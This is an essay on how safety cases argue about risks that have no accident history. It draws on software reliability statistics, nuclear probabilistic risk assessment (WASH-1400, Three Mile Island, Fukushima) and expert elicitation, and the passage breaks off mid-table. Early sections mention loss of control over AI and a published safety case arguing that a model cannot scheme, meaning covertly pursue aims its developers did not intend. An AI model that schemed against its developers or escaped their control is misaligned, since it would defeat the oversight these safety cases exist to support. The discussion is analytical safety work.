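# How safety cases argue about hazards that have no accident record

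## What a safety case claims, and why counting accidents cannot support it here

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms write one before a major decision, such as whether to start up the plant, and a regulator then checks it for flaws. Much of the evidence in an ordinary case comes from experience. Engineers know how often a common type of pump seizes because thousands of those pumps have run for years. The worst accidents often have no such record. No AI model has ever escaped its developer's control and caused a catastrophe, so the frequency of such an event can't be estimated from past cases. Aircraft builders have to show that some failures will stay so rare that there would never be enough of them to estimate a rate.

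*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". The argument is a hierarchy of claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence (test results, analyses, operating records) supports the claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. The top claim must also be about an outcome, because a claim such as "We followed the standard" describes the developer's conduct without explaining why that conduct makes harm unlikely.

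Two further terms, hazard and risk, come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety standards that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A tank of flammable solvent is a hazard even if it never leaks, while the risk depends on the odds of a leak and a spark and on how many people work nearby. If records exist for similar tanks, an assessor can start from the base rate, which is how often the event has occurred per year, per hour or per use in comparable cases.

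Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. A simplified version, with each piece of evidence beside the sub-claim it would support, looks like this:

| | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year | Sub-claims 1 to 4 together |
| Sub-claim 1 | The developer has found the ways in which the model could cause such an event | A risk identification report, with outside checks |
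| Sub-claim 2 | A model below certain levels of ability could not cause it in any of those ways | A record of consultation with named experts |
| Sub-claim 3 | This model is below those levels | Test results, and a report from outsiders who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour |
| Sub-claim 4 | It will stay below them while the case is in force, even as users find better ways to prompt and extend it | A forecast from past trends, with a margin for a year of improvement |

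Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. The claim in the top row contains a frequency, one in ten million per year, but nothing in the right-hand column measures a frequency.

The safety case is a British method, which *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Under the Act, a nuclear plant needs a licence, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. The offshore oil industry adopted the method later, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. Work on a Ministry of Defence standard, 00-56, began in early 1989, according to Geary in *Safety Management*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used that standard's definition of a safety case in 2024, when it set out to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence. It noted that Anthropic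 and Google DeepMind had already written something similar into their own policies.

AI developers still make little use of safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, who reviewed the case from outside the company, report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the model already exists, whereas in older industries a safety case starts with the design and lasts until the plant closes.

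### Three ways to lack a count

When a new system of a familiar kind has no record of its own, an assessor can use the base rate for similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out two ways this can go wrong. The systems with available data may be unrepresentative of their kind, or the new system may not belong to that kind at all, because it contains something none of the others had. With software, it is hard to tell whether a new system belongs, since no one has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is like building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and if so, how similar the two are.

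Even a perfect record on similar products gives only limited confidence in the next one. Suppose a company has used the same development method for *n* products, and all *n* met their reliability target. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next product to meet its target with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is, if anything, optimistic, because it treats every project as a fair repeat of the last.

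Other events are too rare to count even though engineers understand them well and the systems run in large numbers. For critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of seeing such a failure. A fleet could therefore have a failure rate several times the target and still, more likely than not, retire with a clean record, so the regulator would learn very little from that record about whether the fleet had met the target.

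Some events have never happened and may have unknown causes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, include loss of control over AI among them and say that the lack of relevant historical data hampers any estimate. This is a worse problem than extreme rarity. For the aircraft failure, engineers have a mechanism and a target and lack only the observing time. For loss of control, nobody can be sure that the list of possible causes is complete, and nobody has established that the probability is small.

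A new reactor has the first two problems. Its pumps and valves have long records and earlier reactors have run for decades, but there have been too few severe accidents to calculate a rate for a particular design. A new airliner is in much the same position, although earlier airliners have far more operating hours than earlier reactors. Their record is probably least relevant to the new airliner's software.

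A frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the limit of current ability, has all three problems. People have used its predecessors heavily, but a developer builds the new model to do what the old ones could not, so it resembles them least in the abilities that would make it dangerous. Barrett and colleagues make the related point about the DeepMind case that the company will be working to add many of the abilities whose absence keeps the model safe. The available evidence differs by hazard, though. Criminals broke into computers long before AI could help them, which gives assessors of AI-assisted hacking a baseline that assessors of loss of control don't have.

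### Chance in the world and doubt about the assessment

A probability in a safety case can mean two things. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, separates them using the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. If a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail on one demand in a thousand, that figure describes chance in the world. Software has such a probability too. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur, but which circumstances arise is a matter of chance.

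The assessor, however, does not know that the shutdown system's failure probability is one in a thousand. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. A statement about the system therefore needs two numbers, such as a failure probability below one in a thousand and 99% confidence in that claim. Fitting a better valve changes the failure probability, while running more tests changes only the assessor's confidence.

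The chance that a safety argument is wrong can be far larger than the risk it calculates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might cause a disaster. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but the chance that the safety assessment contains an error might be one in a hundred, or even one in ten. The article concludes that this chance of error mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. The error rates are rough, drawn partly from a count of flawed statistics in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The actual risk may also be far below the upper bound, because a bad argument for safety does not make a collider dangerous. But if the argument is wrong, the 10<sup>-40</sup> figure gives no information about the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (2008),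 which examined assessments of the same kind of experiment, concludes that the reliability of the argument needs its own evaluation, especially when the stated probability is tiny and the stakes are high.

### What a clean record can prove

If the accident has not happened, perhaps its absence is itself evidence. It is, and the amount is easy to work out.

Let *p* be a system's probability of failure on demand. It passes one test with probability 1 - *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 - *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When that number is small, a clean run would have been a surprising piece of luck for a system as bad as *p*. Confidence that the true failure probability is below *p* is then about

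1 - (1 - *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Bishop and colleagues give the standard example of a system that survives 4,602 demands without failing. Since 0.999<sup>4,602</sup> is almost exactly 0.01, the tests support a failure probability below one in a thousand with 99% confidence. The 0.01 is the chance that a system with a failure probability of one in a thousand would pass every test. To get from there to the chance that the system is that unreliable or worse, the assessor needs some opinion about its failure probability from before the tests. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely gets an exponent of 4,603 instead of 4,602, which makes no practical difference after thousands of tests.

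For small *p* the number of clean tests comes to roughly 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion, per hour | about 3 billion hours | about 4.6 billion hours |

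A patient laboratory could complete the testing in the upper rows, but the bottom row would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. By the same arithmetic, the top claim in the AI sketch, one in ten million per year, would need about 46 million years without an accident.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. Running ten thousand copies side by side cuts the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Feeding in test cases faster than real time works for a system that receives an input once a day or once a month, but it does little for flight control software, which receives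 ten or more every second.

Fixing faults as they appear does not make the calculation work either. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

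Littlewood and Strigini also express the result as a probability. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another thousand before it first fails, and the same holds for any length of time. To believe after a thousand-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed it beforehand, and the real support for the claim is then whatever justified that earlier belief.

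All of this assumes that the tests match real use, with each situation coming up as often in testing as in operation, and that the testers notice every failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a product's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. Failures are harder to notice in a program that produces advice or computer code, where a wrong answer can look right, than in a shutdown system, which either stops the reactor or does not. Whether tests of AI models match real use is still disputed.

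Doubt about these assumptions limits how much confidence testing can justify. Suppose an assessor gives the assumptions a 95% chance of holding and treats the tests as worthless if they do not. A failure-free run that would otherwise justify 99% confidence then justifies about 94%. Further tests can raise that figure towards 95% but not past it. Bishop and colleagues note that this doubt is generally harder to quantify than doubt from having too few tests, and that quantifying it is likely to involve expert judgement.

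Regulators and developers still have to make decisions, so they use several substitutes for an accident count. Reactor engineers calculate the chance of an accident they have never seen by combining the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Where data on those smaller failures is also missing, specialists can estimate the probabilities through a formal procedure for expert judgement. An assessor can also claim a cautious upper bound on the risk instead of a best estimate. Developers of critical aviation software show that they followed demanding rules for design and development, rather than measuring a failure rate. AI developers have so far relied mainly on the argument in the table above, that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm.

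## Calculating an unseen accident from its parts: reactor risk assessment

In 1975 the United States had about 50 large nuclear plants. Together they had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a core melt. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only melt rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year. At that rate, the 100 reactors expected by about 1980 would have had a core melt every eight months on average.

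Engineers had far better records of the smaller failures that have to come before a meltdown, such as stuck valves and power cuts. They also knew that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and that the fuel melts only if the cooling fails or the reactor makes more heat than the cooling can remove. Someone with the plant's drawings can therefore work out which combinations of ordinary failures would melt the core, and calculate how often each combination should occur. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

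PRA is attractive because nobody has to guess the chance of a meltdown directly. US officials tried to do that in 1957 by polling experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. They put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". PRA still involves some guessing, but mostly about the chances of events that engineers have seen happen, such as a technician forgetting to reopen a valve.

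### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive fragments inside it continue to decay. Operators can shut a reactor down in seconds, but this heat can still destroy the core hours later if nothing carries it away. Plants therefore have several backup cooling systems, and much of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) concerns the chance that all of them fail together.

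An event tree starts with an initiating fault, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. It splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails, until every path ends in either a cooled core or a damaged one. The analyst calculates the rate of each path by multiplying the rate of the initiating fault by the probability of each branch on that path.

The branch probabilities come from fault trees, each of which starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to its possible causes. If any one of several causes would be enough, they meet at an "or" gate, and their probabilities roughly add as long as those probabilities are small. If the failure needs all of the causes at once, they meet at an "and" gate, and their probabilities multiply as long as the causes are independent.

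Take a made-up plant that loses its normal cooling 0.01 times a year, or once a century, and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Suppose a pump's motor fails to start on 0.4% of demands, its valve sticks on 0.3%, and on another 0.3% somebody has left it switched off after maintenance. Any of these is enough to stop the pump, so its failure probability is about 0.01. The event tree then has three paths:

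| Pump A | Pump B | Result | Rate per year if the pumps fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core cooled | 0.0099 |
| Fails | Works | Core cooled | 0.000099 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damaged | 0.000001 |

The calculated accident rate is one in a million per year, from three numbers that a plant's owner could check against maintenance logs.

The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. They may come from the same factory and depend on the same power supply, and a technician who left one switched off may well have left the other off too. When several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason, this is called a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. Both pumps then fail from a shared cause with probability 0.001. Each pump also fails separately with probability 0.009, so the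 probability that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, which makes the accident rate about 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per year, eleven times the earlier figure.

Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. If the shared cause disables all three pumps, the accident rate falls only from 1.08 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 1.00 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The calculation that treats pump failures as independent gives a hundredfold reduction, to 10<sup>-8</sup>. A pump of a different kind, driven by steam instead of electricity, would probably do more. The shared fraction, one tenth here, is now the most important number in the calculation. It is also the hardest to measure, because joint failures are much rarer than single ones.

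### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full-scale PRA of nuclear plants was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed 60 people over three years at a cost of about four million dollars. They screened thousands of accident paths and concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They thought the true probability might be up to five times higher or lower.

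The team then estimated the harm by combining possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. They estimated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody, and that the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people or more was one in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that is one in a million per year, the same probability the study gave for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city.

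Rasmussen's team accepted that they could not prove their list of accident paths was complete. They considered a serious omission unlikely because they had identified every significant source of radioactivity in a plant and understood the physical processes that could melt fuel. This let them work backwards from melted fuel, which leaves far fewer ways to overlook an accident than trying to imagine everything that might go wrong in a power station.

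After criticism from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside specialists, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound. They argued that event trees and fault trees only apply logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five.

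The reviewers' sharpest criticism concerned common-cause failure. Boiling-water reactors stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, and Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods were fully independent, all three would fail with probability 10<sup>-12</sup>. If one failure in a hundred also disabled the other two rods, the probability would be about 10<sup>-6</sup>. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, 10<sup>-9</sup>. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind", the reviewers wrote. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is 500 times higher.

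They preferred a rough estimate based on an actual failure. Testers had once found the rapid shutdown system of an American-designed reactor in Germany out of action, the only such case in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. Multiplying the failure rate of one in 659 reactor-years by those two weeks gives about a 6 in 100,000 chance that the system is broken when it is needed. That is four to five times the study's estimate.

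Lewis and colleagues also objected that Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump cut-off that had lowered the calculated risk from one type of accident tenfold. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk. Some errors overstated the risk. Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a serious fire in 1975.

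One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further than his colleagues. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complicated as a reactor and be highly confident that the melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. His objection is hard to answer using the calculation itself, because the operating record alone could support only a modest claim, and any stronger claim depended on the trees being right.

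The power industry thought the reviewers were too harsh. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's results were at most four times too optimistic and were probably too pessimistic. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the host asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were. Lewis agreed that this was exactly the position.

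The review was much more favourable about using PRA to compare risks within a plant. In one of the two reactors, the largest single contributor to core melts was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned. A finding like this can hold despite large errors in the total. If every pump and valve fails three times as often as the analyst thinks, the estimated overall rate is badly wrong, but the largest contributor is probably still the same valve.

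The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the regulator's response to Congress on 18 January 1979. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in its decisions. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. When they quoted the overall results, they also had to mention how hard it is to be confident in probability estimates far below what experience has established, which was essentially von Hippel's point.

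### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that normally carried away its heat. Backup pumps started, but the valves on both their lines were shut, apparently since a routine test two days earlier. This was a common-cause failure much like the one in the worked example. Operators opened the valves after eight minutes. Meanwhile, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system had opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators turned it down because a misleading instrument reading made them think the system held too much water. About half the core melted, though the containment building kept most of the radioactivity in.

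The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was of a kind that the Reactor Safety Study had ranked as important. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, and the study's event and fault trees were a better guide to where an accident would start.

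They were less useful for predicting what the operators would do. A fault tree can easily include a technician who forgets to open a valve, because that happens at a roughly steady rate. Trained people who turn down a working safety system because they have misunderstood the state of the plant are much harder to include, because there are many possible misunderstandings and each depends on what the instruments show.

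The accident neither confirmed nor refuted the core-melt figure, because one accident was mildly surprising on the study's central estimate and not very surprising on its high one. The reviewers had counted 659 reactor-years by 1978. At the central estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about one in thirty. At the top of the study's range, where the rate is five times higher, the chance is about one in seven.

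### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The three running reactors shut down and their diesel generators started. Within an hour a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The flood cut off power from all six of the reactors' emergency generators and disabled many of the switchboards and batteries that might have made up for the loss. All three cores melted over the following days.

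The probability of losing all six generators was close to the probability of a wave that size. An analyst who gave each generator a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing and multiplied the six probabilities together would have put it at one in a trillion. The same wave struck all three reactors, so a calculation that treated each reactor separately would also have missed the chance of three meltdowns in one week.

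The tsunami was largely absent from the calculations in any case, because Japanese risk assessments of the period dealt mainly with failures that begin inside a plant. An accident path missing from the tree adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is. TEPCO already knew about the hazard, because in 2008 its engineers had calculated that a large earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site. The company responded by asking for further study.

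### Calculated and observed rates

Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which is enough to compare the calculations with experience. The answer depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled plants in the United States | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
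| Reactors destroyed in those accidents | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Those five plus four early reactors with partial melts | 9 | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

The four in the last row are Fermi 1 near Detroit (1966), Lucens in Switzerland (1969) and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). All were early designs unlike today's plants, and in some only a small part of the fuel melted. Chernobyl is also disputed because the reactor that exploded there in 1986 was a Soviet type that Western countries did not build.

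If the true rate were one in 20,000, we would expect about one core melt worldwide by now. The chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more independent melts about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence against the figure. But the three melts at Fukushima were not independent, and whether to count them as one or three is the common-cause problem again. Counting accidents is probably better for estimating how often a country will face a nuclear emergency, while the risk from owning one reactor should be estimated by counting reactors.

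The date of a comparison between predicted and actual accidents also matters. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with three sets of operating records, one of which added the US Navy's reactors to the world's commercial ones. It concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. Nobody had yet looked inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and investigators did not establish how much of the core had melted until the mid-1980s.

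These figures are an imperfect test of the Reactor Safety Study, which covered American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Rasmussen's team warned against projecting its figure onto the reactors of the year 2000, because designs usually improve with experience. Owners did change their plants after each accident, so the historical rate may well overstate the present risk. Still, the worldwide rates in the middle two rows are three to five times the study's central figure, at or just inside the edge of its stated range. This suggests that the estimate was not wildly wrong but that Rasmussen's team was too sure of it, which fits what Lewis and colleagues said in 1978.

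Much lower figures deserve more suspicion. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC warned readers to treat calculated core-damage rates below one in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution because of the remaining uncertainties in PRA. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is only about 18%, so even the whole world's experience could do little to confirm the rate.

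### How the United States uses these calculations now

American regulators have gradually given PRA a larger role without letting it decide a licence alone. The two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52 of the federal nuclear regulations, consist largely of fixed requirements written for water-cooled reactors. According to the law firm Orrick's briefing *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC began looking in the mid-2000s for ways to use more risk calculation. This led to Part 53, an optional third route. The NRC approved it on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April.

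Another law firm's briefing, K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules and central under Part 53. The new rule uses PRA to decide how important each piece of equipment is to safety and to plan for emergencies and security. The analysis should cover outside hazards and the effects of having several reactors on one site, both of which mattered at Fukushima.

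The rule's wording is looser than "central" suggests. The version of the eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in force in July 2026 requires an applicant to carry out a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The applicant uses the results to choose which accidents to analyse and to check that the plant has enough layers of protection, and must update the analysis at least every five years. The rule also requires a deterministic analysis for a set of serious accidents that the design must withstand. In this analysis, the applicant assumes that the accident happens and checks whether the plant copes, counting only equipment classed as safety-related and the human actions that the rules cover. The plant must therefore be able to survive these accidents even if their calculated probability is very low.

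The NRC is still changing its rules. A final rule amends Parts 50 and 53 to let applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports a further proposal that would bring more risk-informed methods to existing and new plants.

Part 53 gives PRA its largest role for the reactors whose parts have the shortest operating records. Many of the new designs use coolants such as molten salt or liquid metal, and their pumps and valves have little or no commercial history. The NRC's guidance for judging whether a PRA for such a reactor is good enough is a trial version.

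### What the method needs

A PRA can only be as good as the records of the parts. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert estimates for many steps in an accident, as long as the experts had dealt with events of that type. They asked for extra caution where nobody had any experience, such as with the bursting of a reactor's main steel vessel. Borrowed data can also mislead, because a valve's record in a chemical plant may be a poor guide to how it behaves in the heat and steam of a reactor accident.

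The analyst also has to know how the parts connect. Reactor engineers can trace a cable on their drawings to see whether two pumps share a power supply. Developers of AI models have nothing comparable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that event trees and fault trees can be adapted to AI, but point out that developers lack a full blueprint of a model's logic because training fits its internal structure to data. A fault tree for an AI accident can include the people and safeguards around the model, but it can't yet break the model itself into parts with known failure rates.

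Finally, the list of accident paths has to be nearly complete. According to the NRC's history of risk assessment, fault trees gave realistic odds only when there was enough data and engineers were imaginative enough to think of the important sequences. Reactor engineers had the advantage of working back from a single physical event, melted fuel, but they still missed things. After the Reactor Safety Study, analysts and plant operators learned that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail and drain the reactor, and they found links between systems that had looked separate. They also found new ways to rescue a plant partway through an accident, so not every correction raised the calculated risk.

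## Using expert judgement where measurements are missing

Some numbers in a reactor risk assessment cannot be estimated from operating records. For example, there are few recorded cases of molten fuel touching a steel wall, so an analyst who needs the probability that the wall melts through has to rely on judgement. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining such probabilities from specialists and combining them.

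The argument for a formal procedure is that judgement enters every safety case anyway. An analyst with two conflicting experiments has to decide which to trust. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), a study of five American plants, acknowledged that this choice depends on the analyst's own experience, and that the resulting probabilities are subjective in any probabilistic risk assessment. The Reactor Safety Study's figure for control rods was also a judgement, although it was calculated as the geometric mean of two guesses.

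Analysts who rely on expert judgement can name the experts, record their reasons and test them on questions with known answers, so that reviewers have something specific to challenge. The NRC developed its procedure for using expert judgement after critics objected to earlier practice. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the procedure's principles, which include choosing experts who disagree, training them to resist common biases and documenting the results in full.

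### How a panel produces a number

For NUREG-1150, the NRC set up seven panels of 3 to 10 experts. It used them only for questions that mattered a great deal to the risk and had no widely accepted data. One panel estimated how often the seals on the main coolant pumps would fail and how large the leaks would be. Another estimated the chance that molten fuel would melt through the steel shell around the reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

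The NRC chose people who had published on the subject, drawing them from industry, academia, and its own staff and contractors. Its analysts then had to define each quantity exactly. "How likely is the seal to fail?" is too vague, because the answer depends on the type of seal, the temperature and how long the pump has gone without cooling. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing an experiment that would settle the question, even if it would be too expensive to run.

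The NRC's experts next received training, mainly because people tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. They practised on almanac questions and saw how well they had done. They then had one to four months to study the real questions, run calculations and look for more data. The analysts suggested ways to break each question into parts, since earlier research had found that this improves accuracy.

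The panel then met to discuss methods. Experts often changed their preliminary views after hearing how colleagues had approached a problem. They did not share their estimates at the meeting, because people drift towards a group's opinion without noticing. Each expert gave estimates afterwards, usually in a private interview with one person trained in elicitation and another who knew the engineering.

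Experts in such studies usually give a range instead of a single figure. They commonly give three numbers: a low value that the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can give a misleading result. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead puts half the weight near each expert's range and keeps the disagreement visible. The NRC combined its experts' probability distributions with equal weights, then had each expert check the write-up of their own estimate, and used the results in its event trees.

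### When experts disagree about earthquakes

Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so specialists disagree about how strong they can get there and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. By the late 1980s, two programmes had used expert panels to estimate the earthquake hazard at every nuclear site east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute ran the other for the industry. The NRC's staff considered both sets of estimates equally valid, so NUREG-1150 contains earthquake results for each. At Peach Bottom, the average rate of core damage from earthquakes was about 25 times higher with Livermore's estimates than with the industry's.

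The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the nuclear industry and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in seismic hazard studies were procedural rather than technical. American nuclear sites now use its method, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the current guidance. Specialists argue for their preferred models in front of a team of evaluators, who question them and then give each credible model a weight. The evaluators must represent the spread of informed opinion rather than promote their own theories, and a separate panel of reviewers watches the process. The standard, as quoted by Sandia National Laboratories, is to capture the "center, body, and range of the technically defensible interpretations".

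This keeps a minority view in the calculation, where it can have a large effect. Suppose the evaluators give 90% weight to a model in which dangerous shaking occurs once in 100,000 years, and 10% to a model in which it occurs once in 1,000 years. The weighted average is about once in 9,200 years, and 92% of it comes from the minority model. No measurement can show which weight is right, yet cutting that model's weight from 10% to 5% would nearly halve the calculated hazard.

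### Weighting experts by their record

Weighting experts equally gives one who is usually wrong as much influence as one who is usually right. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, called the classical model, in the 1980s. Experts answer the real questions along with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

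Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events in fact occur. With the three-number format, a well-calibrated expert should see about 5% of the true answers fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be these expected shares, *s*<sub>i</sub> the shares the expert achieved, and *N* the number of questions. The analyst calculates

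2*N* Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Experts could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, and an expert whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions, with a cut-off of 0.05 and invented informativeness scores:

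| | True answers below range | In lower part | In upper part | Above range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | | |
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 86% |
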